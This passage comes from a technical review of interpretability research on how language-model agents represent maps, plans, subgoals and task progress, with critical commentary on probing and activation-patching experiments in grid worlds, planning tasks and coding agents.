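Most of the improvement in accuracy may not involve the map. Shuffling the final walk destroys the information about which words are neighbors, yet the Qwen3 base models did nearly as well with a shuffled walk. The models had evidently learned from the demonstrations to rule out words that had already appeared in the examples. Larger commercial models benefited more clearly from the real walk. With reasoning off, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations and did much worse when the walk was shuffled. This is good evidence that a current model can use a layout learned from its prompt, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its hidden states, so we don't know whether it uses a map like the one in the Qwen models.

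#### From grids to web pages

Matsutani and colleagues also tried demonstrations on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites. The model gets a page's HTML, a goal and the correct actions so far, and must choose the next click, selection or text entry. The demonstrations came from different websites than the 177 test tasks, but the share of correct steps still rose with more demonstrations. Performance also improved on Othello and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a hidden rule.

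For the web tasks, however, they did not probe for a map of the site or erase one. Demonstrations also teach a model the answer format and which kinds of elements people usually click, and either could raise the score. Because the prompt includes the current page and a correct history, the model can often choose the next step without knowing how the site's pages connect.

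## The map and the plan inside a grid-world agent

A model shown the whole grid in its prompt doesn't have to infer the layout from a walk, but it still has to combine the relevant facts before it can choose a move. Arghal and colleagues tested how much of the grid can be read from gpt-oss-20b's hidden states just before and just after it reasons about its next move, and whether those states also contain a plan. They found an approximate map and traces of a plan. They also concluded that the map is non-linear, but their experiment can't establish that.

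### The agent and its grids

The grids are square, with sides of 7 to 15 cells, and range from empty rooms to mazes without loops. Each cell is one token, and numbers along the edges label the rows and columns. The prompt explains the symbols and tells the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. Each prompt shows only the current grid, not earlier moves. The researchers set the model's reasoning effort to low, because at high effort it didn't finish reasoning about large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

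The tests covered five grid sizes and six obstacle densities, with ten grids of each kind and ten runs per grid. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal. The share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Mirroring, rotating or transposing a grid made no statistically significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. The agent therefore doesn't seem to depend on a habit such as heading for the bottom right corner.

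### A map read from three tokens

The probes read the hidden states at layers 7, 15 and 23 for three tokens that separate the prompt from the model's reply: a marker that closes a message, a marker that opens the next one, and the word "assistant". The same three tokens recur between the reasoning and the final answer, so the researchers could compare the hidden states before and after reasoning. None of these tokens describes the grid, so whatever the probes find there must have come from other tokens through attention.

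Each probe takes a hidden state together with the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and predicts whether that cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A fifth label marks the padding that fills smaller grids up to 15×15, so that one probe can handle every size. Running the probe on all the cells produces a complete map. One version of the probe is linear, and the other is non-linear with 1,024 intermediate units.

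Before the agent began reasoning, the non-linear probe at layer 15 labelled around 70% of cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7%, on 11×11 grids, where the linear probe got 39.1%.

Both figures need to be compared with a baseline. The outer wall takes up 40 of the 121 cells in an 11×11 grid. Guessing "wall" for those cells and "open" for the rest, without using the hidden states, would get 119 cells right (98%) in an empty room and about 87 (72%) in a maze with corridors one cell wide. So if the overall accuracy counts all cells equally, the non-linear probe may do no better than this baseline.

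The probe's training partly explains this. A grid has only one agent and one goal, but the researchers repeated the rarer labels until all labels were equally common, which tends to make a probe use "agent" and "goal" too often. It correctly labelled the agent's cell 72–100% of the time and the goal's 83–99%, depending on the grid size, but it also gave these labels to several nearby cells. Walls were harder to recover. Probes trained for a single grid size had fewer false alarms for the agent and the goal, but on grids of 11×11 and larger they missed the true cells much more often, so some of the blur in the map comes from the choice of probe.

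The best evidence for a map is that, even on 15×15 grids, the most probable cells for the agent and the goal were on average less than two horizontal or vertical steps from their true positions. Always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 steps if positions were spread evenly over the interior. The hidden states therefore evidently contain the approximate positions of both. Information about the goal was already present at layer 7, and both positions were sharpest at layer 15.

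### What the linear probe could not draw

Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the environment non-linearly. But the linear probe would have failed on this task whatever the hidden states contained. It gives each label c the score

s_c = w_c · h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c.

For a given grid, the hidden state h is the same for every cell, so w_c · h is just a constant. The difference between the scores for "wall" and "open" is then

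D(x, y) = αx + βy + κ,

where only κ depends on the hidden state. The boundary between the two labels is a straight line, and a different hidden state can shift it but not turn it. With several labels, each one gets a single convex region of the grid, that is, a region without dents or holes.

Scattered walls don't form such a region, and neither does the outer wall. Suppose the probe correctly labels the opposite corners (0, 0) and (10, 10) of an 11×11 grid as walls. The centre is halfway between them, so

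D(5, 5) = ½ [D(0, 0) + D(10, 10)] > 0,

and the probe prefers "wall" to "open" there too. If it gets all four corners right, it has to label the entire grid as wall. To leave any floor at all, it must get at least one corner wrong.

The simplest linear code would have one component of h for each cell, equal to 1 for a wall and 0 for floor. The linear probe would fail even on this code, because it would have to use the component for (3, 7) only when the coordinates are (3, 7). That requires multiplying a function of the coordinates by a component of h, and a weighted sum can only add them. The same problem arises with disc colours in Othello, where a linear probe could read ownership and the player to move but not their product. A non-linear probe can approximate the multiplication, so it would do much better whether or not the model's own code was linear.

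### Probes that would settle it

For walls, the obvious solution is a separate linear probe for each cell, as in the Othello experiments and the maze experiments of Ivanitskiy and colleagues. The coordinates then select the probe instead of being part of its input. The score should exclude the outer walls, which are the same in every grid.

The agent's position needs a different question. Suppose the model stores the agent's column and row along two directions, which is as linear as a code for position can be. A linear probe for "is the agent in the middle cell?" would fail, since no weighted sum of x and y is highest in the middle and lower on every side. But a linear probe can still choose among the cells. Give the cell in column i and row j the score

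2(ix + jy) − (i² + j²).

This equals x² + y² minus the squared distance between the cell and the agent. Since x² + y² is the same for all cells, the agent's own cell always scores highest. A linear regression that predicts the row and column directly would work equally well. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found that such coordinates can be linearly decoded from a model trained on walks through grids, with an R² of about 0.93.

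If these linear probes failed on new grids while non-linear probes with the same outputs succeeded, that would be evidence for a non-linear code. The existing results don't suggest such a code. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model on a partly explored 5×5 grid, using a separate linear probe for each cell. The probes labelled 96.3% of cells correctly, compared with 60.7% for always choosing the most common label. That grid is much smaller, so the result may not carry over to a 15×15 maze.

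Arghal and colleagues also ran one comparison that is fair to the linear probe, in which they predicted the length of the shortest path to the goal. This length is a single number, so the probe doesn't have to select a cell.

| Probe | Mean error before reasoning (steps) | R² before | Mean error after reasoning (steps) | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.40 | 0.42 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Non-linear | 3.16 | 0.40 | 2.67 | 0.36 |

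The non-linear probe has a smaller average error, but the linear probe has a higher R², so neither is clearly better. The linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden-state values, recovers most of the information about distance that the larger non-linear probe can.

### The map after reasoning

After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate. Okcu and colleagues also found that the position was harder to decode after reasoning, in their case on a fixed grid with a key and a door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's representations away from the layout and towards choosing a move.

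The model may simply not copy the map forward. The probes read different tokens before and after reasoning, and the activations at the earlier tokens don't change as the model writes more text. The grid is still in the context, so later tokens can attend to it. This may be unnecessary by the end of the reasoning, because the text usually contains the chosen move by then. The drop shows that these three tokens carry less of the map than the earlier three did, not that the model as a whole has lost access to it.

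### Moves that fit the map

An agent can make a bad move because it represents the grid wrongly, or because it represents the grid correctly but chooses badly. We can't always tell which from its behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues therefore decoded a map before each move, placed the agent and the goal in their most probable cells, and worked out which moves would be optimal if the map were correct. The table shows, in percent, how closely the agent's moves match the optimal ones on the true grid and on the decoded map.

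| Grids | Optimal on true grid | Optimal on decoded map | Errors on true grid that are optimal on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9×9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11×11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13×13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15×15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Density 0 (empty) | 100.0 | 94.6 | – |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
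| Density 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| Density 1 (maze) | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were errors on the true grid. The researchers take the second figure as evidence that a substantial share of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

 

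Even a bad map could produce a fairly high figure. In an open room with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are optimal, so a map with the agent and the goal in random places would make any given move optimal a little under half the time. Small errors in the map can also raise the figure. If the goal is directly to the agent's right and the agent moves UP, the move is a mistake on the true grid, but it becomes optimal if the probe places the agent one row too low. The figure is highest in sparse grids, where such coincidences are common, and lowest in mazes, where usually only one move is optimal. A useful control would shift the agent and the goal on the true grid by random errors as large as the probe's, and count how many of the agent's mistakes are optimal on the resulting maps.

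The true grid also predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded map does, at 86.9% against 82.5%. On 7×7 grids, roughly 8.5% of moves were optimal only on the true grid and 1.3% only on the decoded map. On 15×15 grids, both shares were about 13%. If the agent acted on the decoded map, clearly more moves should be optimal only on that map than only on the true grid. Where the two maps disagree, the error often seems to come from the probe.

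Arghal and colleagues blame the use of a single cell for each position, which discards the probe's uncertainty. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most probable cells for the agent and for the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But ten candidates for each allow up to 100 combinations. If a move counts when it is optimal for any of them, adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it, even if the extra candidates are arbitrary.

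#### What this says about goals

These results fit an agent that tries to reach the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid. They also fit an agent with a simpler habit, such as stepping towards the G unless a wall is in the way, which would do well on both the true grid and the decoded map when there are few obstacles. To support a claim about goals, the decoded map would have to predict the agent's mistakes better than both the true grid and randomly distorted maps. The comparison should also include other possible goals.

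In the study's experiments with keys, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run when a locked door blocked the way. With the door removed, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers suspect that the agent learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys in games usually lead to it. An agent can therefore reach its stated goal almost every time while something else also influences its moves.

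### A plan in the same tokens

The researchers also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves from the hidden states of the same three tokens. Their decoder is a small transformer with one slot for each future move. Every slot reads all three hidden states, and the decoder predicts the ten moves at once. If it predicted them one by one, it could build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions, even if the hidden states contained only the first move. They trained the decoder on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300. A prediction of N moves counts as correct only if all N match the agent's actual moves.

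The two-layer decoder did best overall. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the model's hidden states before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it. The states after reasoning gave better predictions for up to four moves, but the earlier states were better from five moves on. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model has a longer but vaguer plan before it reasons, and focuses on the next move afterwards.

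The evidence for the longer plan is thin. Before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, which is at most 22 of the 300 test runs, and the first seven in 3.8%. The average run in this test was only 4.93 moves long. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but agents often go straight for several cells and seldom turn back, which makes their moves easier to guess. Someone who knew that the goal was below and to the right, and chose between DOWN and RIGHT at random, would match a given five-move route made up of those moves 3.1% of the time. The decoder's results also show this regularity. After a correct first move, it got each of the next four right about 65% of the time on average, far more often than it got the first move right.

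Another reason to doubt that the decoder found a plan is that the agent chooses each move from a new prompt showing only the current grid, so it can't carry a plan from one move to the next. The second to tenth moves come from later calls to the model. Hidden states from the first call can predict those moves if they contain a plan that the later calls work out again independently, but also if they contain only the direction of the goal. The map is easier to decode before reasoning, which could be why longer routes are too.

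The researchers argue that the decoder isn't solving the maze by itself, because a four-layer version did no better than the two-layer one. But the larger decoder may have overfitted, since there were only 3,000 training runs. A better test would use cases where the agent takes a poor route. If the hidden states predicted that route better than the optimal one, the decoder would be unlikely to have computed the route from the map alone.

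The result for the next move is more reliable, but the decoder is right only two thirds of the time, even though the model usually gives its move a probability close to 1 after reasoning. The decoder is therefore missing information that the model evidently has. Most likely, the move is available elsewhere, for example in the reasoning text, and the model retrieves it when it writes the answer.

### Replacing the hidden states

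To test for causal effects, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal in both grids, and the model chose an optimal move in each. They patched hidden states from one run into the other at four places: all the grid tokens, only the cells that differed, the tokens before the reasoning, and the tokens after it.

Patching a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 runs, but patching all layers at once did. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs where it should have.

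The success with all layers is unsurprising, at least for the grid's tokens, because replacing all their hidden states is much the same as printing the other grid. The failures at layer 23 are also unsurprising if the layers are counted from zero, as is common. The model has 24 layers, so layer 23 would then be the last, and no layer would be left to pass a change in its output to later tokens. The failures at layer 7 are more surprising, because most of the layers could still have used the new grid. By then, though, later tokens had already received information from the old grid through the first few layers. The researchers think the information is spread over many layers, so changing one isn't enough. Edits to Othello networks also had to cover several layers.

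According to the paper's appendix, patching all layers always works, but according to the main text, it works only at the grid's tokens and the token just before the action. If the main text is right, patching every layer at the three tokens before reasoning did not affect the move, so the map that the probes read from those tokens would not affect it either.

### The same grid in different words

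The format used to describe a grid makes a large difference to how well a model navigates it. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested Llama models on a 5×5 grid without obstacles, in six formats. Two gave coordinates (as structured data or in chess notation), two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two described its rows or columns in prose. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials with structured coordinates, but in only 30% with the symbol grid, its best format without coordinates. The largest model, with 90 billion parameters, reached the goal in 98% of trials with structured coordinates.

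Martorell then fitted linear regressions from the smaller model's hidden states to 50 numbers, one per cell for the agent and one per cell for the goal. This avoids the problem with coordinates because every cell has its own weights. The regressions beat a shuffled control at every layer and in every format, so hidden states throughout the network contain some linear information about the grid. However, a regression fitted on one format mostly failed on the others. It did somewhat better on the other format of the same kind, such as when it was fitted on structured coordinates and tested on chess notation.

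Across all six formats, the activity of 448 individual units consistently correlated with the agent's column, 258 with its row and 373 with whether it was at the edge. No unit tracked the same grid square in every format, so none behaved like a place cell in a rat's brain, which is active when the animal is in a particular spot. The model seems to have a few format-independent signals for the coordinates, alongside a much larger code that depends on the wording.

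The model hardly needs the shared signals for this task. Silencing the units for the agent's position left the success rate at 62%, compared with 59% for the intact model. Another 286 units correlated in every format with whether the chosen move brought the agent closer to the goal, and silencing those lowered the rate only to 55%. For the structured coordinates alone, 59.7% of all units correlated with whether the move was correct, and silencing that many left the model unable to produce coherent answers. When so many units correlate with a variable, the correlation is little evidence of what any one of them does.

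#### Above, below, left and right

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim for a linear code in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and read the hidden state just before the full stop. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly and did as well as non-linear ones. However, the sentence contains the word "above", so the model only had to carry it forward a few tokens.

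Stronger evidence of a spatial code would be that relations combine like directions in space, so that the vector for "above" plus the vector for "right" gives the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full latent space, the cosine similarity between such sums and the actual vectors averaged 0.40 for the four flat diagonals, which means the direction of the sum accounts for about 16% of the actual vector's squared length. The similarity rose to 0.99 after a projection onto a few principal components, which keeps the dimensions in which the relations vary most and drops most of those in which the sums differ from the actual vectors. A small part of the latent space is therefore arranged like a diagram of directions, but most of what distinguishes these vectors lies outside that part.

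Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the hidden state and had the model name where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases overall, and in every case for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5% for "behind". The edits clearly affect the output, but success required only that the model produce the right word, so adding a direction that simply makes the word "above" more likely would also succeed. A harder test would require the model to infer something, such as which of three objects is highest after one of them has moved.

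#### Positions the text does not state

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used three tasks in which the model has to work out the answer: combining several relations between objects, tracking which way someone faces after a series of turns, and finding the final coordinates of a point after instructions to move, reflect, rotate or rescale it. The models had to choose an answer immediately, without writing any reasoning.

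In English, linear probes reached an R² of up to 0.38 for relative positions and 0.40 for final coordinates. The highest value, 0.46, was for coordinates in Chinese. For the direction someone faced, R² was about zero in every model and language, and accuracy on that task was at most 28%. These scores are far below those for printed grids or place names, but the tasks are harder because the answer isn't in the text.

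Positions were about as decodable from Llama-3-8B as from Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-3-8B answered far fewer questions correctly, at most 4% in any task. A score that low on multiple-choice questions suggests trouble with the answer format, so the model may have had partial information that its answers didn't reflect.

The code also seems fragmented, since An and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features related to space and only 12–18% of them were shared between tasks. In the coordinate task, patching the middle layers moved the answers towards those for the other starting situation, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. Patching the final layers had little effect. This is better causal evidence than the single-layer patches in gpt-oss-20b, and it concerns a position the model had to compute.

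An and colleagues suspect that written reasoning would stabilise these short-lived representations by putting the intermediate positions into the text. If so, the benefit may not be visible in the hidden states that follow. In gpt-oss-20b, the map was harder to decode after reasoning, perhaps because a position already written in the text doesn't have to be stored in the hidden states as well.

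## Goals, subgoals and task progress

Probes could locate the goal in a grid-world agent's hidden states, but the prompt had already marked it with a G. The model may have carried that symbol forward without representing it as something to reach. Researchers who want to know what an agent is trying to do have probed for four different things. In the small grid with a key and a locked door, they would be:

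- The goal named in the prompt is the square marked G.
- A subgoal is an intermediate target that the prompt doesn't name, such as fetching the key. An observer could infer it from the agent's moves.
- Progress is the agent's chance of finishing from its current state. It might rise when the agent opens the door.
- Goal-relevant facts are the parts of the environment state that affect which move is best, such as whether the agent has the key.

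A probe for goals, subgoals or task progress can succeed by detecting something else correlated with its target. For example, a progress probe could score well by detecting which tasks are easy.

### Facts an agent can leave out

An agent can act well without a complete description of its environment. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, make this precise with state abstraction, a theory from reinforcement learning. An abstraction is a function φ that replaces each state s with a shorter description φ(s), so that several states can share one description. How much it can leave out depends on its purpose:

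- To predict the world, two states may share a description only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each possible next description with the same probability.
- To value actions, they may share one only if every action a has the same value Q*(s, a) in both. This is the expected future reward if the agent takes a and then acts as well as possible.
- To choose an action, it is enough that the same action is best in both.

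In their test task, an agent moves objects between containers in a row. It can step left or right, pick up an object or put one down. In one of their examples, the agent stands at Basket A:

| Container | Contents now | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket A | car, key | car |
| Basket A | creature, letter | creature |
| Basket B | beer | empty |
| Crate A | coat | beer, coat |
| Basket C | crown | crown |

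The agent should end up holding any object missing from the target, so it has to pick up the letter and the key and move the beer to Crate A.

A description for predicting the world can leave out only the containers' names, which no action changes. A description for valuing actions can also leave out the crown, which is already in the right place. It must include the agent's position, the objects within reach or in hand, the next object to handle and the remaining stops on the route. With this description, the agent could finish the job but couldn't predict what it would find in Basket C. To choose its next action, the agent needs to know only that the letter is next and within reach.

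### Which facts the probes recovered

Llama-2-13B reached the target in 3% of cases when the prompt contained two worked examples, and in 88% after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Li, Cao and Cheung probed the hidden state from which the model predicts its next action, before and after fine-tuning. Their probes were non-linear, but linear probes did about as well for most facts. They report a recovery rate similar to Garg's score for Othello, where 0% means no better than guessing labels at their usual frequencies and 100% means a perfect score.

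| Fact | Purpose it serves | Before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container names | none | 21 | 18 |
| Contents of containers now | predicting | 4 | 8 |
| Contents in the target | predicting | 11 | 11 |
| Agent's position | predicting, valuing | 17 | 98 |
| Objects in hand | predicting, valuing | 32 | 29 |
| Objects within reach | valuing | 44 | 91 |
| Stops on the route | valuing | 0 | 59 |
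| Next object | valuing, choosing | 12 | 80 |
| Direction of next object | choosing | 18 | 92 |

Fine-tuning made most facts that help the agent act much easier for probes to recover, but the full contents of the containers remained nearly unrecoverable. The paper concludes that competent models keep a goal-oriented description and discard the rest, but "discard" is too strong because these probes read only a single hidden state. Probes that read the hidden states at the tokens naming the objects recovered the current contents about 96% of the time. The model still has this information and can retrieve it through attention, but it doesn't gather all of it at the token where it chooses an action.

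Probes score highest on the next object and its direction, which is the least surprising result. These are almost the words that the model is about to write, so a probe would find them in any model that does the task well. The stops on the route are better evidence of a plan because the model has to compare the current situation with the target to work them out, although the next action can largely be inferred from the first stop.

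A variant of the task gives stronger evidence that relevance to the goal matters. In the original task, an object's colour is a distraction. In the variant, the agent must also paint objects, and may not paint an object the colour it already is. The probes recovered whether a nearby object's colour differed from a given colour at a rate of 38% in the variant, compared with 0% in the original. The rate for the colours themselves stayed low, at 2%. The variant's prompts also mention colours more often, which may account for some of the change.

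Li, Cao and Cheung argue that Othello can't separate these kinds of description, because one can recover most of the board from the set of legal moves. That can't be right late in the game, because with five empty squares there are at most 32 possible sets of legal moves, far too few to determine the colours of 59 discs. But a weaker version of the argument holds. Most discs can affect whether some later move is legal, so tracking nearly all of them helps a network predict whole games.

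### What competence at many goals implies

The container models learned one kind of task. An agent with many different goals has to keep more information about its environment, since a fact that is irrelevant to one goal may matter for another. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a strong version of this. If an agent achieves every goal in a large family, including multi-step goals, almost as often as the best possible policy would, then its policy determines an approximate model of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a). The approximation improves as the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals.

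The proof extracts the model by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent can press a left button and then try to have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a right button and try to have it open more than k times. The door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times but only a 38% chance of opening more than seven times, so a competent agent presses the right button when k = 6 and the left button when k = 7. This switch shows that the door opens about 70% of the time. More pushes give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for other states and actions yields the whole transition model.

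This procedure never examines a hidden state. It combines the agent's choices across many goals, so the model is a property of the whole policy and need not exist in any one vector. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. If a reversible non-linear function scrambled a network's hidden states and the next layer undid it, the network would behave exactly as before, but a linear probe might fail. A theorem about behaviour alone therefore cannot guarantee that hidden states encode the model linearly.

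The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and shows that goals with just two subgoals are enough for recovery. It also describes how recovery fails when every state produces the same observation. The best policies can then be the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

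### Planners trained on random walks

The theorem suggests that broader training should produce a better model of the environment, and a study of fine-tuned planners partly supports this. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to write complete plans for two tasks. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks three to five blocks in a given order, one at a time. In Logistics, an aeroplane delivers packages.

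The study compared three kinds of training data: optimal plans, random walks whose last state became the goal, and random walks that never revisited a state. Every model that wrote only actions reached the goal in at least 97% of new problems of the same size.

A test of what the models had learned about the rules stopped each plan at a random step and appended every possible next action, valid or not. From the middle layers on, a linear probe on the hidden states at the action's tokens separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly for all three kinds of data. An action's validity doesn't depend on the goal, so this result concerns the rules of the environment. Every model in the comparison was fine-tuned, however, so the experiment doesn't show how much the original Gemma already encoded.

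#### Some facts are easier to score

Linear probes for individual facts about the state had mixed success. They worked best for whether the arm was empty, and worst for which block was on which and where each package was. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models only partly recovered the world.

The perfect score for the empty arm is weak evidence of even that much, because the action's name gives the answer without any need to track the blocks. The probe reads the tokens of an action and predicts the state after it. The arm is always holding a block after it picks up or unstacks one, and always empty after it puts down or stacks one.

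The poor scores may also be misleading, as the researchers acknowledge, because some facts are rarely true. They used the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of true cases that a probe finds) with precision (the share of its positive answers that are right). Suppose a probe correctly labels 90% of true cases and 90% of false ones. Its F1 score is 0.90 if the fact is true half the time, but only 0.64 if the fact is true a tenth of the time, because false alarms are then as common as correct detections. One block rests on another particular block much less often than the arm is empty, so the scores could differ even if the model encoded both facts equally well.

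#### Knowing the rules and reaching the goal

The kind of training data made a much larger difference to the models' outputs. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of plans in which the model assigned every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. The last two columns give the percentage of larger Blocksworld problems in which the model reached the goal.

| Training plans | Valid above invalid, Blocksworld | Valid above invalid, Logistics | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 blocks |
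|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, no repeats | 36 | 33 | 53 | 6 |
| Optimal plans | 9 | 4 | 59 | 14 |

Models trained on optimal plans gave almost all their probability to a single action. Probes could still identify which of the other actions were valid, so the probes weren't just detecting the probability the model gave each action.

Models trained on random walks learned to favour valid actions, but they never reached the goal with six or more blocks, even though 72% of their six-block plans contained only valid actions. This may be because the walks were short and often returned to earlier states. Removing the repeated states partly fixed the problem, but the models then no longer clearly preferred valid actions.

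Random data doesn't always help. When Li, Cao and Cheung added random legal moves to their container plans, the average recovery rate for the facts needed to predict the world fell from 31% to 27%. The two studies are compatible, because random walks in Blocksworld and Logistics clearly improved the output probabilities, while the validity probes did well with all the training sets.

### Subgoals without labels

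In the planning tasks, the prompt states the goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) left the goal out. It trained a six-layer transformer to predict the moves of expert agents in a 7×7 grid with eight coloured cells. Each agent had to visit six colours in a fixed order, made up of three pairs such as 0–1, 4–5 and 2–3. The four possible pairs were the subgoals. The transformer received the observations and moves, but no rewards and no labels for tasks or subgoals.

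A linear probe identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% of the time from the middle layers on, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe assigned a higher probability to the right subgoal as the agent moved and its target became clearer. Kobayashi and colleagues describe this as a belief about the agent's goal.

The probe's accuracy could also come from information about the agent's past. Once an agent has stepped on colour 4, its subgoal must be 4–5, so the last colour visited determines the subgoal during the second half of every pair. If both halves take equally long, combining this rule with a guess among the three or four remaining possibilities in the first half would be right about 65% of the time. If the probe's 50% is an average over all steps, it could therefore be reached without the transformer inferring where an agent is heading.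 A better test would use only the steps before the agent reaches the first colour of a pair.

#### Steering towards a subgoal

Interventions provide better evidence. For each subgoal, the researchers trained a matrix U that changes the hidden states at one layer by

h ← h + U h,

while the transformer's weights stayed fixed. They used labelled examples for this step. By switching between the matrices in the right order, they could usually guide the transformer through a new sequence of 12 colours, twice as long as any in its training data. The edits worked best near the middle of the network, although the subgoals remained decodable in later layers.

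The transformer had evidently learned how to reach each colour, and a linear edit was enough to select the destination. This doesn't establish that the transformer normally uses the probe's directions to choose a destination, because the researchers trained the matrices to produce the behaviour.

They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find the subgoals without labels. It produces a code z_t that determines the edit at step t:

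z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}.

Here z̃_t is a proposed new code, and β_t is between 0 (keep the old code) and 1 (switch to the new one). The metacontroller learned to improve the transformer's predictions while putting as little information as possible into the codes. During this training it had access to the whole trajectory, including later moves. The values of β_t settled close to 0 or 1, and the switches coincided with changes of subgoal.

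When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the pretrained transformer together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. They therefore had to freeze the transformer, which suggests that its hidden states already separated the subgoals.

A second experiment, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks to coloured squares, tested whether a code stands for a destination or only for a particular route. Codes for a colour were taken from some layouts and inserted in others. The codes carried over to new situations, though not reliably. The robot reached the chosen colour in 36% of trials, compared with 23% without the edit. For an order of colours absent from the training data, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

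Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose codes instead of individual moves, with a reward only for completing a whole sequence. This reached a high success rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not succeed within a million episodes, because moves sampled from the pretrained model completed the sequence only about once in a million attempts, which left it almost no reward to learn from. CompILE, an earlier method for discovering subgoals, did not succeed in that time either. Learning over codes also failed when the metacontroller had to choose a new code at every step, so it matters that a code stays active until the agent has reached its subgoal.

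### Progress in coding agents

A coding agent's task is usually to repair a program so that it passes certain tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The models worked on real software problems from two benchmarks, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. Half the runs took at least 52 steps, but the median number of edits was two.

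After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed, whether it passed all the tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it had broken a test that used to pass. Linear probes then predicted these properties from hidden states, on tasks they hadn't been trained on. The table shows the AUC on SWE-Bench-Pro, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.

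| Property | Laguna, first layer | Laguna, best layer | Qwen, first layer | Qwen, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Has broken a test | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The probe for parsing was nearly at its best after one layer, before the model could have analysed much of the program. The model may have recognised the programming language instead, since SWE-Bench-Pro contains several and parsing errors may be more common in some than in others. On SWE-Bench-Verified, which is all Python, the probe's AUC was below 0.60.

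Predictions of the other three properties improved more with depth, which is consistent with the model having to compute them. But a probe could predict these properties fairly well just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. The original program fails the required tests, and by definition it has neither improved nor broken anything, so every hidden state before the first edit has a negative label. If half the hidden states come before that edit, and half of the later ones belong to programs that pass, a probe that detects only whether an edit has happened would get an AUC of 0.83 for predicting whether the program passes.

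The study's shuffled-label control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with every possible cue. The probes' success on the other benchmark doesn't rule it out either, because the same cue is available there. Test results are another possible cue, since the agent runs tests and reads the output. To isolate knowledge of the program, researchers could use only hidden states from after the first edit and before the agent has tested the new version.

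#### Predicting later versions

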